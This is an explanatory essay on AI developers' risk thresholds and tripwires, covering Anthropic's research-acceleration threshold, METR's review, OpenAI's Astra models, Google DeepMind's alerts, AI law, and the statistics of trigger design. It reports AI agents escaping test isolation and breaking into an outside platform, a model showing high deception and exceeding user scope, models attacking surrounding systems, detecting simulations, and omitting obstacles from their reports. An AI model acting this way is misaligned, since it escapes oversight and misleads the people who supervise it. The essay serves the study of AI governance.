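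By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its models were nearing the top scores on many of its tests.

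The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

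METR was right about that. If Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, just under the threshold of a factor of two, its public statement was accurate, but a reader could not have guessed that the company was so close and thought it might have crossed. Under the 2025 rule on doubt, Anthropic would probably have had to act as though it had crossed the threshold, but the company had dropped that rule in February.

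METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. These positions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

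### Measuring the pace in October

METR also made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

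Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

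The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR plotted each model's score against time, dating unreleased models from when most employees could first use them. The slope of the line through these points is the pace of improvement, and the acceleration is the slope after October 2025 divided by the earlier slope. An outside reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The table includes one of those results alongside METR's own.

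| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgment, including private evidence | About 2 |

The range in the second row is wide because the data don't determine how far apart an index should place easy and hard tasks on its scale. Suppose last year's model gained 10 points, and this year's model solves a group of tasks that defeated every earlier one. If the scale puts those tasks 20 points higher, the pace has doubled, but if it puts them 14 points higher, the same test results mean the pace has risen by only 40 percent. METR said that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8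 covers only errors in the models' scores, not this uncertainty.

Analysts must also choose whether to fit one line through the recent models or allow for a sudden jump. Anthropic's larger Mythos models may have brought a single big improvement, which would make the line steeper without showing that progress will stay that fast. METR concluded from the scores of newer, unreleased models that a jump alone could not explain the data. But dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. The difference matters for a threshold meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, because a one-time jump doesn't compound.

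The acceleration estimate depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. dprkay's comments put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15.3. If the earlier pace had been 14.5, the acceleration would be exactly 2. METR thought that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 might have exaggerated the change. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

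METR's baseline also differed slightly from the policy's. METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires double the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 17 points a year, for instance, a recent pace of 29 would be only 1.7 times as fast. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may be correct, but the public figures don't establish it.

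The condition about causes is easier to meet. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest. But by October 2026, METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Even if that guess is well off, automated research would still be a plausible cause.

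#### Evidence that outsiders couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

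Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason when the danger is rapid progress itself, but it also means that a company will often have good grounds to hide the evidence that it has crossed this threshold. METR could at least say where something was missing, which readers of the August risk report could not have inferred from "not yet by a factor of 2".

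### From "may imminently meet" to met

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its first public sale of shares. Investors can sue companies that leave important risks out of such a document, so Anthropic had a stronger legal reason to be candid there than in a voluntary report. Cotra reported that by the first week of November the company was telling investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In August it had told the public only that the acceleration was below a factor of two.

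Anthropic then determined that it had met the threshold because it expected the pace of progress to double, while judging that its newest model did not meet it. The July wording allows both conclusions, since a company can expect a doubling without having a model that could replace its research staff or one that has already caused the doubling. The expectation was reasonable, because METR's best estimate was already close to two, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

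A threshold based on what a company expects is useful for a danger that grows gradually. If Anthropic's threshold had required an observed doubling, the company could have waited for more models, argued about the scale of the index, and discovered only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold. But outsiders have a much harder time checking an expectation than a measurement, especially when they can't see the forecasts behind it.

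#### What followed from crossing

Under the policy, Anthropic's work past this threshold would include the security research already among its public goals. The company would also keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. It would systematically examine its models for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings, and publish the results in risk reports reviewed by at least one outside party.

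Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet them alone. It says developers should show that even the best-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse their models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use one to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

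The judgment about the newest model mattered because the policy calls a model "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. The guaranteed external review covers only such models, so it might not apply when a crossing is merely expected. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", but a clear lead is unlikely while several developers report similar progress.

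Before the share sale, critics doubted that Anthropic would slow down by itself. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wanted its other proposals to apply to everyone. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

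On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay in training. Crossing the threshold did not in itself require a delay, because in February Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause. The company can also delay for other reasons, as it clarified in April, so the date alone does not show that the threshold caused the delay. The delay would count as the action this tripwire was supposed to produce only if Anthropic delayed because the threshold had been crossed, or because of one of the two situations in which it still promises to wait. A voluntary delay would still show that the company is willing to slow down, but the company could end it whenever it chose.

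## Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made if-then commitments much like Anthropic's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a conditional promise to halt development as a feature that such policies share. In 2026 OpenAI declared for the first time that a model had crossed its highest threshold, and a few weeks later it cancelled a release because another model did not meet a different kind of standard. By then lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had attached legal duties to companies' thresholds.

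### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is *High* if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, for instance by giving novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. It is *Critical* if it could create a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

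OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also sufficiently minimize them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The April 2025 version went further and required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders know less about the staff who supply the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company says the team still exists.

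The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old clause, but under them the minimum OpenAI must meet depends on its least careful competitor. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, and OpenAI stood at 8 when a rival released a similar model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, as could any other company with the same clause, and each could truthfully say that its own change had added little to the risk.

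### Acting on a threshold in doubt

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High and switched on the safeguards for that level. As with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, the precaution did not stop the release.

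OpenAI then applied the same approach to hacking. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

The Critical threshold was harder to apply. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. No test score corresponds to "many" or "hardened", so somebody has to judge whether a model meets the threshold.

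OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the company's conclusion on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

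By then OpenAI had already accepted delays, although it could not be sure that its threshold had been crossed. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many training and testing jobs involving Astra stopped until they could meet stricter security rules. The company also estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down.

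OpenAI had another reason to stop besides the threshold. In July its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It might have done both even if Astra had been only mediocre at hacking.

It is also unclear how OpenAI applied its rule about halting development. Some work on Astra continued in August under tighter controls. This was consistent with the 2025 wording if only a confirmed crossing counted, but not if "cannot rule out" counted as a crossing and OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards. When OpenAI confirmed the crossing, it announced in the same statement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

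### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled that release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the new version showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

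GPT-6.1 had therefore missed a standard for *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, whereas High and Critical describe what a model can do. OpenAI had already referred to strengthened alignment "thresholds" in its September statement on Astra, and had described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. But the company does not appear to have published a pass mark. On the day it cancelled the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said of its new safety practices, "We're working on a framework to codify these practices."

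Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying within scope and authorization. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also quotes Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, who compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is apt, except that carmakers have to meet a braking standard that regulators have published. Because OpenAI had not published its definition, it could have lowered its standard without anyone outside the company knowing.

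A pass mark for alignment is also hard to set. OpenAI built tests to see whether a model would attack the systems around it when its task was too difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. If there had been 300 tests, a model that attacks 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all of them (0.99³⁰⁰). In a job with 10,000 agents, a 1 percent rate would mean about 100 attacks.

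Other tests of the same model were less reassuring. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day of the cancellation. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. OpenAI had called the model "our most aligned model to date". Both findings may be correct, because the tests differed, but they show how much a company can influence the result by choosing the test.

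Jackson argues that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Companies face commercial pressure in such decisions, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the cancellation. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new version took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether these mixed results would have passed in September.

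### A rule with a time limit

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). As before, the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions and the board committee oversees them.

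The more precise tripwires are inside the training process. Under a rule that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they don't need proof of a breach to stop.

The August rule may have been first tested on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

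The safeguards in the November account rely less on people. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central control can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop works for internet access because a connection is fairly easy to recognize, but it would be much harder to automate a judgment that a model has become too deceptive.

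### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, covers misuse such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. It also covers AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might resist human control.

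Below a critical level, Google sets an *alert threshold* on its tests. The alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. If *C* is the test score that corresponds to the critical level, *r* the rate at which scores rise, *t* the time between tests and *m* an allowance for measurement error, the alert should be no higher than

*C* − *rt* − *m*.

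An alert threshold needs lowering whenever AI progress speeds up. Suppose the critical score is 80, scores rise by 4 points a month, tests take place every three months and the allowance is 5 points. The alert should then be set at 80 − 12 − 5, or 63. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the alert should fall to 51. If it stayed at 63, a model that scored 60 would not trigger it, and that model's successor could reach 84 before the next test.

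Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a version in the next few months might. It sped up its work on protections and released the model. The alert gave the company time to prepare, which Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted. But an alert that leads only to preparation is easy to honor, and Google still has to decide for itself when a model has reached the critical level.

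### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop the largest models. They must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law does not set the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach from January 2027.

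The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable under their own criteria.

| | May a company rewrite its thresholds? | Who can penalize a breach? | Maximum penalty |
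|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if it publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, on similar terms | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Yes, if it sends the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

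In all three places, the company gives notice after it has changed its rule. Anthropic could have withdrawn its commitment to pause under any of them, as long as it published or submitted the new text. The state penalties are also small. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover, since annual revenue of $500 million is almost $1.4 million a day.

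California also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. When a model is close to a threshold, a company can usually find a reasonable argument that the model is below it, so the law is better suited to punishing a company that ignores a threshold its model has clearly crossed or lies about its tests.

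A company can also choose which promises to include in the documents it is legally required to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out its practices for the California and EU rules, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the legal framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage as a systemic risk, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But a prosecutor may find it hard to enforce a promise made only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI's alignment bar was not in the legal framework, the company could probably have released GPT-6.1 without breaching its duty to follow that framework.

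The EU goes further than the two states in giving a regulator the power to judge models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The company still judges first, but the Commission can reach a different conclusion from the same ambiguous evidence.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for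 hiring auditors.

OpenAI has presented an assessment program as part of its commitments under the accord. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run.

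Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including supporting evidence, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That makes it harder to hide a disagreement about a boundary case, but OpenAI's leadership still decides what to do about the disagreement.

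Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for starting without being forced to.

The US government has also judged a model release without publishing a threshold. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Such a request can delay a model that its developer considers safe. But developers can't prepare for an unstated threshold, and the public can't check whether officials apply the same one to the next company.

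## Design features that keep a trigger credible

Two organizations that measure the same danger with the same instrument and promise to act at the same threshold can still act years apart. One may wait for proof that the danger has reached the threshold, while the other acts as soon as it can no longer rule that out.

### One threshold, two burdens of proof

Suppose an index of danger starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.1 every quarter, reaching the threshold of 2.0 after ten quarters. The organization can only estimate the index, with a standard error of 0.3. One estimate in 20 will be too high by more than 0.49 (1.645 × 0.3), and one in 20 too low by more than that.

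Under a *wait-for-proof* rule, the organization acts when it is 95 percent confident that the index has passed 2.0. It needs an estimate of 2.49, which it can expect in quarter 15. Under a *rule-out* rule, it acts unless it is 95 percent confident that the index is still below 2.0. An estimate of 1.51 is then enough, and that comes in quarter 5. If *σ* is the standard error and *r* the rise per quarter, the gap between the two rules in quarters is

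2 × 1.645 × *σ*/*r*,

which here is about ten. The table shows how the gap responds to changes in the example.

| Change | Wait-for-proof rule acts at | Rule-out rule acts at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 (quarter 15) | 1.51 (quarter 5) | 10 quarters |
| Threshold lowered to 1.7 | 2.19 (quarter 12) | 1.21 (quarter 2) | 10 quarters |
| Standard error halved to 0.15 | 2.25 (quarter 12.5) | 1.75 (quarter 7.5) | 5 quarters |
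| Standard error doubled to 0.6 | 2.99 (quarter 20) | 1.01 (at once) | 20 quarters |

Lowering the threshold to 1.7 adds a safety margin of 0.3. Both rules then trigger action three quarters sooner, but they remain ten quarters apart, and the wait-for-proof rule still triggers it after the index has passed 2.0. The margin also has to cover the time the action takes. If safeguards take four quarters to build, an organization that wants to be 95 percent sure of starting in time has to begin when the estimate reaches 1.11 (2.0 − 0.4 − 0.49), only about a quarter after the index starts to rise.

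Unlike a margin, better measurement narrows the gap. But halving the standard error by repeating a test takes four times as many tests. Doubling the standard error gives the wait-for-proof organization five more quarters before it has to act, while the rule-out organization has to act immediately. A company that wants to carry on therefore benefits from poor measurement under a wait-for-proof rule and from good measurement under a rule-out rule.

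The table treats each estimate as equal to the true index. Real estimates vary around the true value, and an organization that follows its rule has to act on the first one that crosses the threshold. With one independent estimate a quarter, both rules typically act about a quarter earlier than in the table, and the wait-for-proof rule has a 4 percent chance of acting before the index reaches 2.0. With monthly estimates that chance rises to 15 percent, because each extra estimate is another opportunity for a false alarm, as with repeated looks at the data in a clinical trial. The organization would do better to average the estimates three at a time, which cuts the standard error to 0.17 and the gap to less than six quarters, although averaging doesn't help if every test has the same flaw.

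Repeated tests also make it easier to get a preferred result if someone can choose which test counts. If the true index is 1.8, a single estimate has a 16 percent chance of falling below 1.51, which would appear to rule out a crossing. A company that tests five times and reports the lowest result has a 59 percent chance of reporting an estimate that low. The organization should decide beforehand how many tests to run and how to combine the results.

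The choice between the rules depends on which error is worse. Let *a* be the harm from a quarter of unnecessary precaution and *b* the harm from a quarter without necessary precaution. By the reasoning Marzocchi and Woo applied to evacuations, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). Requiring 95 percent confidence in a crossing therefore makes sense only if *a* is 19 times *b*, while the rule-out rule makes sense if *b* is 19 times *a*. If the two harms are equal, the organization should act when its best estimate reaches 2.0.

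### The burden of proof and the indicator

If an organization doesn't say in advance who bears the burden of proof, it will have to decide in a borderline case, when everyone can see which outcome each choice would produce. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe. Anthropic's 2025 policy had already put the burden on the company, so the company could apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without first settling what the model could do.

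But a requirement to rule out a crossing can become too demanding to keep, and Anthropic dropped its rule when the next safeguards looked out of reach. An organization could compromise by weighing the burden of each precaution against the harm it is meant to prevent. It would require ruling out a crossing when the precaution is minor by comparison, and ask for stronger evidence of danger before a step as disruptive as a long pause. It would still have to write both standards down in advance.

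A burden of proof helps little if the evidence arrives after the decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three indicators for AI. A developer can measure early and exactly how much computing power is used in training, but this is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Tests of a model's abilities come later and are a better proxy. An estimate of the risk itself, such as the chance that a model helps someone cause a given number of deaths, is the most relevant indicator but the least reliable. The paper recommends using computing power as a first filter and ability as the main trigger, with risk estimates helping to decide where to set the trigger.

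Other industries set limits on risk directly. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators can apply that figure because they have long records of how aircraft fail. For AI-assisted hacking, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm it does. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A threshold calculated from such numbers would leave a very wide range of cases in which it was unclear whether the threshold had been crossed.

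An indicator may be timely because it measures something other than the risk itself. New York's citywide test rate was available every morning but was a poor measure of infections in classrooms. An organization may also influence its own indicator, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Even with a good indicator, someone has to judge when the threshold has been crossed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists how to make that judgment for AI models as a question the industry has yet to answer.

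### Small steps, and how to reverse them

If the first action takes little money or effort, an organization can take it on weak evidence and with little resistance. In the example, it might begin extra testing at 1.4, tighten security at 1.7 and halt at 2.0. An error of 0.3 in the estimate would then put the response one step too high or too low, whereas with a single threshold the same error could trigger the full response needlessly or prevent any response at all. The Women's Health Initiative's board took a step of this kind when it warned participants about heart attacks and strokes two years before it stopped the trial.

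British nuclear regulators also use two thresholds instead of one. They treat a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Risks in the hundredfold range between them are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, so a small error in the estimate rarely moves a plant from one verdict to the opposite.

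A series of small steps may also make it easier to put off the big one. The self-torturer turned up his dial one imperceptible step at a time, and officials can likewise cite the last precaution as a reason not to take the next. Campi Flegrei has been at yellow since 2012, and splitting yellow into two levels did not settle what would justify moving to orange. Adding levels helps only if the higher levels have thresholds as definite as those of the lower levels.

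Each level also needs a required action. When Whakaari's alert level rose to 2, no one was obliged to stop the tours. AI policies have had similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that lists abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company had not yet set thresholds or chosen safeguards for them. According to Anterola and colleagues, advanced hacking was one of these abilities until Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026, having done neither. The company kept testing for the ability, but no result required it to act.

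The main argument against attaching actions to alert levels is the lobbying over the WHO's pandemic phase 6 once vaccine contracts depended on it. The WHO later stopped linking actions to phases, but that allows a country to have no plan at all. It is better for one body to describe the danger and for every other body to be required to publish what it will do at each level. Under that rule, the tour operators at Whakaari would have had to state before the unrest began whether they would sail at level 2.

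Conditions for standing down make people more willing to act, because they can see how the action will end. They also prevent an organization from relaxing at the first good reading. Suppose the index stops rising at 1.5, and the organization imposes restrictions whenever its estimate is above 1.5 and lifts them whenever it is below. Chance alone would then decide each quarter whether restrictions applied. If the organization lifts them only after two consecutive estimates below 1.2, the probability that any given pair will qualify is about 1 in 40. The scientists at Pinatubo built in waiting periods for the same reason, while New York closed its schools first and then had to devise conditions for reopening them.

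People have to set the conditions for standing down before they have seen how the danger behaves, so those conditions may keep a burdensome measure in place too long. An AI model is a harder case than a volcano because its abilities don't subside. The organization can stand down only if it has better safeguards or better evidence that the model was never dangerous enough to need the measure, and its conditions should specify how good that evidence has to be.

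### The judge and the audience

Someone who would lose from a halt has a reason to read ambiguous evidence as falling short of the trigger. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle's seals and waived it. Sponsors of clinical trials instead give the interim results to a committee with no financial stake in the drug. However, outsiders usually know less about the evidence, and they may be too ready to call a halt because they lose nothing from it.

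Splitting the task between the organization and an independent judge reduces both problems. The organization, or preferably a regulator, states beforehand how bad it considers a false alarm compared with a miss. The judge then estimates the probability that the tripwire has been crossed, without deciding whether a halt is worthwhile. If the organization still rejects the result, everyone can see whether it disputes the estimate or has changed its mind about how bad each error is.

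Publishing the reasons for an override makes it harder to hide a weak one. The officials above Mulloy could not question his waivers because they did not know a constraint existed. But an organization may have good reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic did when it removed details from METR's report that could have helped competitors speed up. It can then give the full reasons to a reviewer and publish the reviewer's verdict.

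Publishing a trigger makes it credible only if somebody will react when it is ignored. In *Why Do Institutions Matter* (2003), the political economist Susanne Lohmann argues that a promise its maker can legally withdraw is still binding if an audience will punish an unjustified withdrawal. Ideally, the audience would also excuse a justified one. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply targets but kept its reputation by explaining each miss to bankers, economists and wage negotiators who could understand the reasons. Voters can impose a heavier penalty, but Lohmann thinks millions of people can coordinate only on simple rules.

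New York's 3 percent rule had a mass audience of parents and teachers who could check it every morning, and Mayor de Blasio feared losing their trust if he changed the rule for a technical reason. Anthropic's policy had a smaller audience that could compare versions and follow a long argument about security but had little power to punish the company. An audience can also punish an organization for keeping its word, as when some users promised to move to a competitor after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

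### A way out that costs something

Lohmann showed in 1992 why an organization might want to be able to break its own rule, using the example of central banking. A government can restrain inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does, but if the appointment is unconditional, that banker will do too little to protect the country against shocks such as a severe recession. A banker who shares the public's preferences would provide that protection but allow too much inflation.

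Lohmann's solution was to let the government overrule the strict banker, but at some loss to itself. In ordinary times, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling, so the banker holds firm. A large shock makes the threat of overruling believable, and the banker gives way just enough to avoid it. According to the summary of her result in Mihov and Sibert's *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (2002), the government never has to overrule anyone, yet the outcome is better than with either kind of banker alone.

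The same logic applies to a promise to stop at a threshold. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten, carrying on would earn the organization $2 million but cost society $5 million, so the organization should stop. In the tenth, an emergency, stopping would cost society $40 million, including $20 million to the organization. The table compares the average loss to society if the organization must always stop, may always choose, or may carry on after paying a penalty that uses up real resources.

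| Arrangement | Ordinary cases | Emergencies | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid promise | Stops | Stops | $4.0 million |
| Free choice | Carries on | Carries on | $4.5 million |
| Penalty of $3 million | Stops | Pays and carries on | $0.3 million |
| Penalty of $1 million | Pays and carries on | Pays and carries on | $5.5 million |
| Penalty of $25 million | Stops | Stops | $4.0 million |

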